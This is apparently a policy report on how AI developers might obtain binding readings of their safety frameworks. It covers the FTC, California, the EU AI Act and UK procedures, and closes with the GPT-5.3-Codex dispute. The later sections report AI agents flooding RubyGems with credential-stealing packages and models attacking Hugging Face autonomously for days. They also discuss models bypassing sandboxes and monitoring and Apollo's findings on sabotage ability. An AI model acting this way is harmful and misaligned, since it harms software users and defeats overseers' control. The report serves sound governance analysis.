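A defence like the one in the original SB 813 would address whether a developer was careless, not whether it followed its framework. An injured person usually has to show that the developer was careless, and a certificate could be good evidence that it wasn't. In a case under SB 53, however, the Attorney General only has to show that the developer didn't do what its framework said, so a careful developer could lose if it had promised more than it delivered.

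Under any of these three bills, including SB 315, a favourable assessment is only evidence unless the text says what the assessment protects the developer from. As evidence, it could help show good faith and perhaps lead to a smaller penalty, but the state and the courts could still read the commitment differently.

Giving a private assessment more force could also create a problem, because the developer usually chooses and pays the assessor. If the assessor's reading bound the state, developers would have an incentive to hire whoever read commitments most leniently.

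### Asking the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission's advice procedure, in *16 CFR Part 1*, lets any person or company ask about something it proposes to do. The answer may come from the commissioners or from the staff, and the difference is very important for the company.

The FTC's commissioners may answer a question themselves if it is substantial or novel and there is no clear precedent, or if the subject is of significant public interest. The staff answer other questions. A question about a frontier developer's safety promise could well meet both tests, though the FTC only promises to consider requests and give advice "where practicable".

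If the commissioners approve a plan, they can later withdraw their approval. But they promise not to take action over what the company did in good faith while relying on the advice, provided it gave them all the relevant facts and stops promptly once they notify it of the withdrawal. Staff advice comes with no such promise. The Commission can rescind it and, where appropriate, start an enforcement case.

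The requirement to stop promptly is easier to meet for a company that runs a model on its own computers, because it can cut off access within hours, although its customers may suffer. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can't recall downloaded copies. It could stop offering new downloads, but the FTC might not accept that this ended the conduct. Developers of open models should therefore expect much less from the FTC's promise.

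The FTC also publishes its advice sooner than the SEC does. It puts the request and the answer, including names and details, on the public record immediately after the company receives the advice. A company can ask the FTC to keep particular information confidential, but the rules don't provide the 120-day delay that the SEC can allow. The FTC might not answer a request that doesn't identify the companies involved.

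### Does a safety promise qualify?

The FTC can take action against a company that deceives consumers, which can include publishing a safety promise and not keeping it. A developer could therefore ask the FTC whether releasing a model in a particular way would make its promise misleading, which is close to asking what the promise means but not quite the same.

To decide whether a statement is deceptive, the FTC considers whether it would probably mislead consumers acting reasonably, and whether the point would matter to them. What the developer privately meant matters much less, which in one way makes the FTC a better interpreter of a framework than most agencies would be. The FTC also regularly decides how ordinary people understand a company's claims.

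But a developer can break a promise without deceiving anyone. Suppose it commits in its framework to switching on enhanced monitoring before release. A week before release, it announces prominently that the monitoring won't be ready and that it will release the model anyway. The FTC might conclude that the announcement corrected any false impression, but under SB 53 the developer may still have failed to comply with its framework.

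The FTC's rules would exclude some of the questions developers most want to ask. The agency won't answer hypothetical questions, and it ordinarily refuses requests that would require extensive investigation or testing to answer. It would probably decline to say whether a model has "high cyber capability". It would be more likely to say whether giving the model to 200 testers is consistent with a promise about "release", because the developer can describe that plan completely in a letter.

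The FTC also ordinarily refuses a request if it or "another governmental agency" is investigating the same conduct or has a current proceeding about it. California's Attorney General opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Reuters reported that several other state attorneys general have said publicly that they are investigating breaches involving OpenAI's models. If the FTC treats those offices as governmental agencies, which seems the natural reading, OpenAI is probably too late to ask about how it contains its agents.

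A company already under an FTC order can use a separate procedure to ask whether a planned action would violate that order. A developer that settles a deception case with the FTC may therefore find it easier to get an answer about its future conduct than one that has never faced FTC enforcement. The order would also give the FTC its own text to interpret, with terms both sides had agreed to.

The industry could instead ask for general guidance. Anyone can petition the FTC to issue an industry guide, which explains how the law applies to a common practice. In a guide on AI safety claims, for example, the FTC could explain what companies should do before they describe a model as "independently tested". This would help every developer without requiring any of them to reveal its plans. But a guide wouldn't apply the law to one company's facts, and the FTC's rules don't guarantee protection for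 those who follow it.

### Getting an answer from a federal agency or a court

The main federal law on agency procedure also allows an agency to issue a declaratory order "to terminate a controversy or remove uncertainty" (5 U.S.C. § 554(e)). The order has the same effect as the agency's other orders, which makes it considerably stronger than staff advice. Energy companies can request this kind of formal decision from FERC's commissioners.

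An agency can issue such an order only about something it has the power to decide, and no federal agency administers developers' frameworks. The FTC might be able to issue an order on whether a statement was deceptive, but it already has an advice procedure for that and would have little reason to use a more formal one.

A developer can't simply send a federal judge its framework and ask what it means, because the Constitution limits federal courts to actual cases and controversies. In 1793, Thomas Jefferson, on behalf of President Washington, asked the justices of the Supreme Court for help with legal questions about American neutrality in the war between Britain and France. The justices declined, and federal courts have refused to give advisory opinions ever since.

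A company can sometimes sue without first breaking the law, however. The Declaratory Judgment Act of 1934 lets a federal court declare the parties' rights if they have an actual controversy. In MedImmune v. Genentech (2007), the Supreme Court allowed a drug company to challenge a patent while still paying for a licence, so it didn't have to stop paying and risk a damages claim first. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't have to release a model before asking a court whether the release would be lawful.

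To get a binding reading, a developer would need a real dispute with someone who could enforce the commitment. A written warning from the Attorney General about a planned release might be enough, but an accusation from an outside group probably wouldn't be. For example, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, claimed that OpenAI broke its commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026), but the group can't sue for penalties under SB 53.

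A federal court is also the wrong place for this dispute. In Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal courts can't order state officials to follow state law. For the same reason, a federal judge hearing a suit against California's Attorney General almost certainly couldn't declare that a developer had complied with SB 53, so the developer would have to go to a California court.

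California's courts can also issue declaratory judgments, but they too require an actual controversy. In Pacific Legal Foundation v. California Coastal Commission (1982), landowners challenged the commission's guidelines on public access to beaches. The state's Supreme Court refused to decide the case because it would have had to guess how the commission would apply the guidelines to particular properties. A developer with only a general worry about the wording of its commitment would be in much the same position as those landowners. It would have a much better case if it had a finished model, a release date and a warning from the state.

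If the developer won, it would have a reading that bound the Attorney General. But the case could take months or years, including appeals, and a frontier model might be obsolete by then. A judgment against the state also wouldn't stop others who had taken no part in the case, such as the four organisations led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, from bringing their own claims. If the developer lost, it would have a clear adverse reading in place of an uncertain one.

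This route therefore makes the most sense for a promise that a developer expects to keep in its framework for years. A reading of what "release" means, for example, could still be useful after several generations of models.

### Tests, audits and promises to the White House

Federal pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 tests models, so it wouldn't settle what a developer's promises mean. Government testers might find that a model can break into well-defended computer networks. That would help show that the model had crossed a threshold in the developer's framework, but not whether the developer's chosen safeguards were the ones it had promised. An executive order also can't by itself stop California from enforcing its own statute.

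If federal testers had already measured a model's capabilities, an authority asked for a ruling could rely on their results. The developer would then be less likely to lose the ruling's protection because of a mistake in its own tests.

The bills before Congress have mostly not dealt with interpreting developers' safety commitments. Some legislators have proposed requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a federal testing programme and require developers to take part before deploying an advanced model. Neither an audit nor a test would require an official to interpret a developer's promise.

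Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, from the same month, is closer to the subject because companies would apply to the government about their own plans. But they would be asking it to waive or modify federal regulations that impeded those plans. Such a waiver wouldn't solve the problem of a developer worried about SB 53, which concerns state law and the developer's own framework.

Major AI companies have also signed an agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly, but NPR notes that it is nonbinding. A developer has little legal reason to ask for a reading of it, because nobody can fine the company for a breach. But if a company falsely told the public that it was following the terms, the FTC or a state could treat the statement as deceptive.

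For a question about wording that affects a release in the next few months, advice from the FTC's commissioners is probably the best option, though it would cover only federal law. A state court's judgment would be much more valuable, but a developer could get one only if it already had a dispute and could wait.

| Route | Who answers | Whom the answer could bind | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
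| Informal letter about SB 53 | California Attorney General's office | Nobody | The act provides no procedure |
| Formal opinion | California Attorney General | Nobody, though courts give it weight | Companies can't ask |
| California declaratory decision | A state agency | The agency | Probably no agency has jurisdiction over frameworks |
| SB 53's federal-standard option | Office of Emergency Services, by regulation | The state | It covers only incident reporting |
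| New York declaratory ruling | The agency that enforces the statute | The agency, with no retroactive change | It is unclear which agency, if any, could rule on a framework |
| Outside assessment | A private assessor | Nobody, unless a statute says otherwise | The assessor doesn't speak for the state |
| FTC advice from the commissioners | The Commission | The Commission, if the company relied in good faith and stops when told | It concerns deception, not compliance with a framework |
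| FTC advice from staff | FTC staff | Nobody | The Commission can still bring a case |
| Federal declaratory order | An agency with power over the question | The agency and the parties | No federal agency administers frameworks |
| Declaratory judgment | A California court | The Attorney General and the developer | It needs a live dispute and takes time |
| Pre-release review | Government testers | Nobody, on what a promise means | It tests the model |

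## Can a developer get one from the European Union or the United Kingdom?

In the United States, a developer struggles to find an authority with power over its safety framework. In the European Union, the obvious authority is the European Commission, which alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its staff will talk to a developer before release, but there is no procedure for getting a binding ruling. The Commission once ran a large clearance system in competition law but gave it up in 2004.

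The United Kingdom has good advance rulings on tax and financial regulation. But it has no law that makes developers follow their safety frameworks, so apparently nobody there can rule on one.

### Clearance under the 1962 rules

European competition law bans agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits justify the restriction. Under the EEC Council's *Council Regulation No 17* (1962), companies could ask for **negative clearance**, which was close to a ruling. The Commission certified that it saw no reason to act against an agreement on the facts it had. Companies could also notify the agreement and ask for an **exemption**, which was close to a waiver and allowed a restrictive agreement because of its benefits.

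While a notification was pending, the Commission also couldn't fine the company for carrying out the agreement as described, unless officials first warned the company that an exemption looked unlikely. Givati's taxpayers avoided asking for a ruling because it exposed them to IRS scrutiny, but a company with a doubtful agreement could notify the Commission and carry on.

Companies sent in tens of thousands of agreements within a few years. Each formal decision required a long investigation and consultation with national officials, so the Commission could issue very few. It exempted some common types of agreement by regulation, much as the SEC later used Rule 144 to replace individual letters. It closed most of the other files informally, often with a **comfort letter**, in which officials wrote that they saw no reason to act.

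### What a comfort letter was worth

Several perfume makers, including Guerlain and Lancôme, sold only through retailers they chose and had comfort letters for these arrangements. When disputes over refusals to supply other shops reached national courts, the European Court of Justice held in 1980 that the letters didn't bind those courts. A judge could take a letter into account and still find the arrangement illegal.

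This was particularly awkward when officials had written that an agreement restricted competition but deserved an exemption. A national judge could agree that it restricted competition but couldn't exempt it, because only the Commission had that power. The contract could then be void even though the Commission had no objection to it.

The Commission could also change its mind because of something a company's rivals did. In 1985 its officials sent a comfort letter to Schöller, a German ice cream maker whose contracts stopped shops from selling other brands. Mars later entered the market, had trouble getting its ice cream into shops and complained. The Commission prohibited the contracts in 1992, and an EU court held in 1995 that the letter hadn't prevented this, because the arrival of new competitors had changed the circumstances.

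### Why the Commission stopped

The European Commission's *White Paper on modernisation of the rules implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999) concluded that it was "no longer possible to maintain" a system in which every exemption needed a Commission decision. Notifications were also a poor way to find the worst conduct, since companies secretly fixing prices had no reason to report themselves.

Regulation 1/2003 ended the system from May 2004. Companies now judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, and national courts can apply the whole test, including the part about benefits. This fixed the worst defect of comfort letters but left companies without a formal answer. The Commission can still declare an agreement lawful on its own initiative, but it had apparently never done so by October 2022, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2022).

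A ruling service for frontier developers wouldn't have this backlog, but it shouldn't copy the immunity from fines during the wait. Otherwise, a developer could release a doubtful model, file a request the same day and be protected until someone read the request.

### Two guidance letters in nearly three years

When the Commission ended notifications, it offered informal guidance on new legal questions instead. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, the conditions were so strict that companies hardly ever got guidance, though the Commission sent a couple of comfort letters during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Commission relaxed the conditions in October 2022.

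A company has no right to a letter under the European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022). The Commission can issue one only if existing law leaves the company's question unclear and a public answer would be useful, for example because a large investment depends on it or other companies are likely to do the same thing. The Commission won't consider hypothetical questions, but it will consider a plan that has reached "a sufficiently advanced stage". This would suit a developer whose model is still in training.

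If a company relies on its letter in good faith, the Commission "in principle" won't fine it. This protection has several gaps:

- The letter stops working if the company's information was materially wrong, and a company can't claim good faith once the facts have materially changed.
- The Commission can investigate the same agreement again, and it doesn't have to revoke the letter before imposing fines.
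- National courts and competition authorities can disagree with the letter.
- If the company withdraws its request, the Commission can use what it learned to open a case.

The Commission sent its first two letters on 9 July 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* (2025). One covered the joint purchase of electric container-handling equipment for ports, and the other covered a car-industry group that would negotiate patent licences together (European Commission, *Report on Competition Policy 2025*, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May reported that the ports letter had conditions, including that each terminal operator remain free to buy on its own and that the group cap the demand it pooled.

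The relaxed procedure took nearly three years to produce its first two answers. Ünekbas (2022), in *The Revised Informal Guidance Regime Brings Little to the Table*, had been sceptical from the start. The law firm Freshfields wrote that the Commission had long been frustrated by how rarely companies asked for guidance. Givati's explanation of why taxpayers rarely ask probably applies here too, and a company that does ask gets a fairly weak promise in return.

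Frontier developers may soon have a use for one of these letters. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss safety. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, pointed out that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and cannot grant such a waiver. But the labs could request a guidance letter, and their question would probably be novel and important enough to qualify. The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, concluded that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they don't keep new companies out. A letter would cover whether the labs could hold the talks, but it wouldn't interpret any lab's safety commitment.

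### Talking to the AI Office

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply with the Act. Signatories promise to write and implement a safety framework. Because the Commission approved the Code, the Commission is better placed than California's Attorney General to judge what a framework should achieve, although each developer sets its own thresholds.

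The Commission's guidelines encourage developers to cooperate informally with the AI Office while they are training a model. A developer could use this contact to ask whether giving 200 outside testers access would count as placing the model on the market. The answer would be useful because it would come from the people who would later enforce the rules. But the guidelines don't make the reply a ruling, and the AI Office has no deadline for replying. EU courts sometimes hold an authority to a precise and unconditional assurance, but officials are unlikely to give one in an informal conversation.

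LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a question that an advance ruling could have settled. Developers must report "serious incidents", but the Act's definition was written for finished AI products. One part of it covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property, so a cyberattack like the one on Hugging Face might not count. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches do count. LawAI notes that neither the guidelines nor the Code binds companies or courts, but considers them the most authoritative reading available short of a court ruling.

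OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident. If OpenAI had asked whether it had to report and the AI Office had said yes, it could not have cited that uncertainty as a reason for not reporting.

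Signatories also give the AI Office their framework and, normally by the day of release, a report on each new model. The Commission has said signatories can count on "increased trust" and that it will focus on whether they keep to the Code. It said that for the Code's first year it would assume signatories were acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet implemented everything. This worked rather like a no-action letter for the whole group, but the year ended in August 2026. A developer that files its report and hears nothing can't assume the AI Office agrees with it.

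Companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, must show that they comply in some other way, "for assessment by the Commission". The guidelines suggest that these companies compare their measures with the Code's, and warn that they may get more requests for information, as Kodama and Chen note. The assessment isn't a full clearance procedure, because it has no deadline and a company whose measures satisfy the AI Office gets no promise of protection.

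### Decisions the Commission can make

The AI Act does provide for some formal decisions. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 computing operations, and it can argue that the model still doesn't pose systemic risks. The Commission can decide this before release, but its decision settles only whether the heavier duties apply. A developer of a leading model would have little chance of winning the argument.

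Article 93 is more promising. If the Commission is considering ordering a developer to reduce a risk, it can first open a "structured dialogue". The developer can then offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Suppose the developer offers to run automated checks on every account that uses a model's cyber capabilities. If the Commission accepts, both sides have an agreed text and a formal decision that it is enough.

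But a developer can't apply for such a decision, because only the Commission can open the dialogue, and it would probably do so only after release. According to LawAI, it is less certain that the Act applies to a model under development than to one on the market, and Huijts argues that testing before a model reaches the market is generally outside the Act's scope. So before release, a developer can't count on getting a decision about its safeguards that binds the Commission.

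This matters more in Europe than in California because the fines are much larger. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $40 billion, the figure used earlier to estimate the cost of delay, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. If the developer had a 20% chance of losing that much, a ruling that eliminated that risk would be worth $240 million, about three times the estimated $77 million cost of a ten-week delay.

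An honest misreading is unlikely to draw the maximum fine, and a fine below the earlier threshold of about $385 million wouldn't justify a ten-week wait. But a developer could make the wait cheaper by launching elsewhere first and delaying only its European release.

The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, whereas SB 53 has no such limit on penalties for breaking a framework. The main legal value of informal contact with the AI Office is probably that a written record of the developer's questions and the officials' replies would be good evidence that the developer had taken care.

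The Commission's public position gives developers little reason to expect more. In September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had sent its first requests for information under the Act and that companies had to prove their services were safe (reported in the Turkish magazine Ekonomist, *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*).

### Sandboxes and protection from fines

The AI Act has one explicit protection for companies that follow official guidance. Article 57 requires member states to run regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a national authority's supervision for a limited time before selling it. If the company keeps to the plan it agreed with the authority and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities can't fine it for breaking the Act. If regulators responsible for other laws also supervised the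 testing and gave guidance, the company is protected from fines under those laws too.

The state sensibly waives only its own fines, so the company still has to compensate anyone its experiment harms. At the end, the company also receives a report on what it did, which other authorities must take into account when they check the finished product.

A frontier developer could probably take a product such as a medical chatbot into a sandbox, but this wouldn't help much with its safety framework. Article 57 covers AI systems, while the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply to the underlying model. Only the Commission enforces those duties, and Article 57 is most naturally read as restraining the national authorities that run and supervise the sandboxes, not the Commission.

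A competition case suggests how EU judges might treat a developer that relied on the wrong authority. A group of Austrian freight companies coordinated their prices after an Austrian court accepted the arrangement as a minor cartel under national law and their lawyers advised them that it was legal. In Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde v Schenker (2013), the Court of Justice held that neither the lawyers' advice nor a national authority's decision could protect them from a fine under EU law. National authorities had no power to declare that conduct complied with EU competition law, so they couldn't create a legitimate expectation that it did. Apple had a similar problem with its Irish tax rulings.

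In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting the AI Office run a sandbox for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would at least put the right authority in charge. But the sandbox would cover products like ChatGPT, and the law would still have to extend the protection to a developer's duties for the model itself.

### British tax clearances

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, must answer some questions in advance. For example, a company planning a takeover in which shareholders swap their shares can ask HMRC to confirm that the deal has genuine commercial reasons and isn't mainly meant to avoid tax. HMRC must decide within 30 days of receiving the information it needs. If it refuses, the company can take the question to a tribunal. A confirmation is void if the company left out a material fact.

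The IRS generally refuses to rule on a taxpayer's purpose because the answer depends on the facts. HMRC does answer such questions, but the applicant bears the risk of an incomplete account. A frontier AI authority might therefore be able to say whether a model crosses a capability threshold, though it would need technical staff to judge the evidence.

HMRC also gives informal clearances where the tax law is uncertain. No statute makes these binding, but the courts can hold HMRC to them. In a 1990 case involving MFK Underwriting Agencies, the High Court said that an assurance must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The taxpayer must also have disclosed everything relevant and made clear that it wanted a considered answer to rely on. The applicants in that case did not meet the test.

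In November 2025 the government announced another service, which would give binding answers for investment projects worth at least £1 billion. Like a service for frontier developers, it would have few applicants, each with a lot of money at stake.

### Individual guidance for financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates British financial firms and will tell a firm how a rule applies to its circumstances. If the firm follows current written guidance in the situation the guidance describes, the FCA treats it as having complied with the part of the rule the guidance covers. This is a stronger promise than an SEC no-action letter, because it comes from the authority itself and concerns compliance as well as enforcement. How far the firm can rely on the guidance depends partly on how formally it asked and how much it disclosed. Customers can still sue, and a court doesn't have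 to accept the FCA's reading.

Since 2016 the FCA has also run a sandbox in which it can offer a firm individual guidance, a waiver or a no-action letter, depending on the problem. A bank that wanted to use a frontier model to advise its customers could ask how the FCA's rules applied to that service. The answer would protect the bank, but it wouldn't cover whether the model's developer had kept its own promises.

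### Who could rule on a safety framework in Britain?

As of late 2026, no British body appears to have the power to give a binding interpretation of a frontier developer's safety commitment, mainly because no statute requires the developer to keep it. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The British and South Korean governments announced the promises but didn't appoint anyone to interpret them or penalise a breach.

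The Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law and, since April 2025, has been able to fine companies without going to court if they mislead consumers. It could conceivably treat a broken safety promise as a misleading claim, as the FTC could in the United States. But it mostly explains consumer law through general guidance, and it doesn't appear to offer anything like the FTC commissioners' formal advice. Any answer it did give would, like the FTC's, address deception and not compliance with a framework.

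The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has much more of the necessary technical knowledge. British courts might hold it to a clear written assurance, as they can with HMRC, but only about how it would use its own powers. It can't fine a developer or block a release. A developer could still ask the institute's testers what they would count as "high cyber capability". Their answer might well be better informed than a lawyer's, but it wouldn't bind the Commission or California.

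## What would a ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex have decided, and what procedure could produce one?

OpenAI had no practical way to get a binding interpretation of its safety framework before it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. By 10 February the Midas Project had accused the company of breaking the framework and therefore violating SB 53. The two sides disagreed about what one line of the framework meant and about how independently the model could act. A ruling could have settled what the line meant, but probably not how independently the model could act, because OpenAI itself had no reliable way to measure that.

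### One line of a table

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets levels for several dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A table lists the risks that such a model creates and the safeguards it needs.

According to the risk column, malicious users could launch many more attacks, and the model itself might bypass the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to contain it. Such a bypass "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could leave OpenAI unable to manage other risks. Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

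In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. These protect against a model that deceives or works against its developers. The entry doesn't mention autonomy.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". The wording could be read as requiring the misalignment safeguards for every model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range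 autonomy, and it had no evidence that this one did.

The Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to trigger the requirement and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place, Nolan reported. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The requirement concerns use by OpenAI's own staff, so it could have applied before the launch, although people mostly discussed the dispute as one about a product release. According to a company post quoted in thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment. The framework doesn't define "large-scale", so it is unclear whether that use qualified. A ruling issued the day before the public release might therefore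 have come too late to prevent a breach.

### Does the requirement need both conditions?

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the column beside it. The only risk in that column that involves a misaligned model depends on long-range autonomy.

A second table in the framework also supports OpenAI's position. Its row on long-range autonomy lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as a potential response for models with High capability in any tracked category. If this applied to models without long-range autonomy, OpenAI would need such a report for every model with High biological capability, which it seems unlikely to have intended.

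The critics can point to the neighbouring entries, where OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse "for external deployment" and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI clearly knew how to attach conditions to safeguards, but it didn't attach one about autonomy.

Their best argument comes from an appendix in which OpenAI lists ways to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. One is to show that the model lacks autonomous capability. This option would be almost useless on OpenAI's reading, because a model without long-range autonomy wouldn't need the safeguards. It makes much more sense if the requirement applies to every model with High cyber capability and showing a lack of autonomy is one way to meet it. The argument isn't conclusive, because OpenAI describes the appendix as illustrative.

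The critics probably have the better reading, but some of them overstate how clear the wording is. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, said it didn't look ambiguous to him, and thezvi agreed. An official working only from the framework could reasonably have decided either way.

### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even if OpenAI was right that both conditions are necessary, it had to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. In April 2025 it had announced that it was working on evaluations for this ability. Ten months later it still had no robust ones, and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group.

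One of the proxies was Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks using a computer's command line. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, up from 64% for its predecessor, according to thezvi. The score is hard to interpret because OpenAI had no robust threshold above which a score would indicate long-range autonomy.

Other evidence in the OpenAI system card points in both directions:

- The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor completed 8. OpenAI itself wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
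- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.
- Irregular, a security company, gave the model a set of multi-stage cyber scenarios that required planning and recovery from setbacks. It solved none of them.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models, though only on short tasks where testers told it to sabotage something. Apollo noted that gains like this may reduce confidence in safety arguments based on a model's inability.

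OpenAI argued that it didn't need the safeguards because of something the model supposedly couldn't do, so Apollo's warning applies to that argument fairly directly. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. On this evidence, nobody could say with much confidence whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy as the framework defines it.

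thezvi argued that OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, and should have treated autonomy the same way. This is persuasive, particularly because under the framework any single round of capability testing shows only a minimum level of ability. But the framework sets no threshold for long-range autonomy and has no explicit rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI could reply that the framework allows leadership and the Safety Advisory Group to use holistic judgement.

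An authority could decide how much evidence the framework demands by interpreting its text, without testing the model. That decision might have mattered more than a ruling on whether both conditions were necessary.

### A request and two possible answers

Imagine that OpenAI had noticed the problem before giving the model to its staff, and that California had a procedure for answering it. An invented request might read:

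> Our Preparedness Framework, version 2, requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment of models with High cybersecurity capability. Does this requirement apply to a model that lacks long-range autonomy? We think not, because the framework describes the misalignment risk as arising "in conjunction with" that autonomy. However, the requirement itself does not mention autonomy, and Appendix C.2 treats a lack of it as something to prove. Next month we plan to give most of our engineers a new coding model, snapshot A, which we are treating as High in cybersecurity. Our monitoring reviews the model's actions afterwards and cannot block them. We believe that snapshot A lacks long-range autonomy, but we have no robust test for this, so we rely on proxy tests and expert judgement. We attach all the results, including those that suggest we are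 wrong. The head of our testing team certifies these facts under penalty of perjury. We are not asking whether snapshot A has long-range autonomy or whether it is safe.

The sentence about monitoring follows OpenAI's admission that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous and therefore wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI couldn't easily have claimed to meet the requirement by relying on that monitoring.

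A favourable answer could be very short:

> The requirement applies only to a model that has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. We have assumed, without checking, that snapshot A lacks that autonomy. If snapshot A has it, the requirement applies.

An unfavourable answer would need to explain what the developer could do next:

> The requirement applies to every model with High cybersecurity capability. You may meet it by showing that snapshot A lacks autonomy, but you have told us you have no robust test for this. Until you have one, you need other safeguards.

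Now suppose that two months later a researcher shows that snapshot A can run a cyberattack for days without human help.

| What people later learn | After the favourable answer, with no safeguards added | After the unfavourable answer, with safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot A lacks long-range autonomy | The ruling protects the developer | The developer has complied, perhaps at unnecessary expense |
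| Snapshot A has long-range autonomy | The state can seek a penalty for the missing safeguards | The developer has still complied |

The favourable answer therefore protects the developer less than it appears to. It prevents the state from arguing that a model without long-range autonomy needs the safeguards, but the developer is still liable if it was wrong that its model lacks such autonomy. The unfavourable answer leads the developer to install the safeguards anyway, which protects it even if it was wrong about the model.

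Those safeguards might be expensive. When OpenAI later strengthened security for evaluating and training its models, it said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Fortune (2026).

A developer might try to reduce its risk by certifying that "our proxy tests did not detect long-range autonomy" rather than that "Snapshot A lacks long-range autonomy." The statement about tests would stay true even if the model later proved to have that capability. An authority that accepted it as sufficient would in effect let the developer treat a model whose autonomy is in doubt as safe. The authority should do so only in answer to a direct question about how much evidence the framework requires, so that everyone can see what it has decided.

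### What happened with later models

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, reportedly operated independently for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Both were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

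A favourable ruling in February could have hurt OpenAI in July. By then OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and its models also seemed to have the autonomy. The state could have quoted the ruling to argue that, even on OpenAI's own reading, it needed the misalignment safeguards for any large-scale internal use. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made essentially this argument without a ruling when he asked where the safeguards were.

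The July attack also raised doubts about another phrase in the framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought the models crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough to meet the "all severity levels" requirement.

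A ruling on "all severity levels" could have been worth far more to OpenAI than one on autonomy, because halting development would cost much more than a fine. But it might not have settled whether a model had reached Critical. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal, and several experts thought the attack on Hugging Face looked like such an attack.

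OpenAI later concluded that its next flagship model, Astra, did meet the Critical threshold. It wrote that its safeguards for such a model had to cover misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model, during development and before deployment.

### Rewriting the sentence instead

OpenAI could have ended the argument about wording by adding "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to its table. Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and company leadership decides, and nobody outside the company has to agree. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

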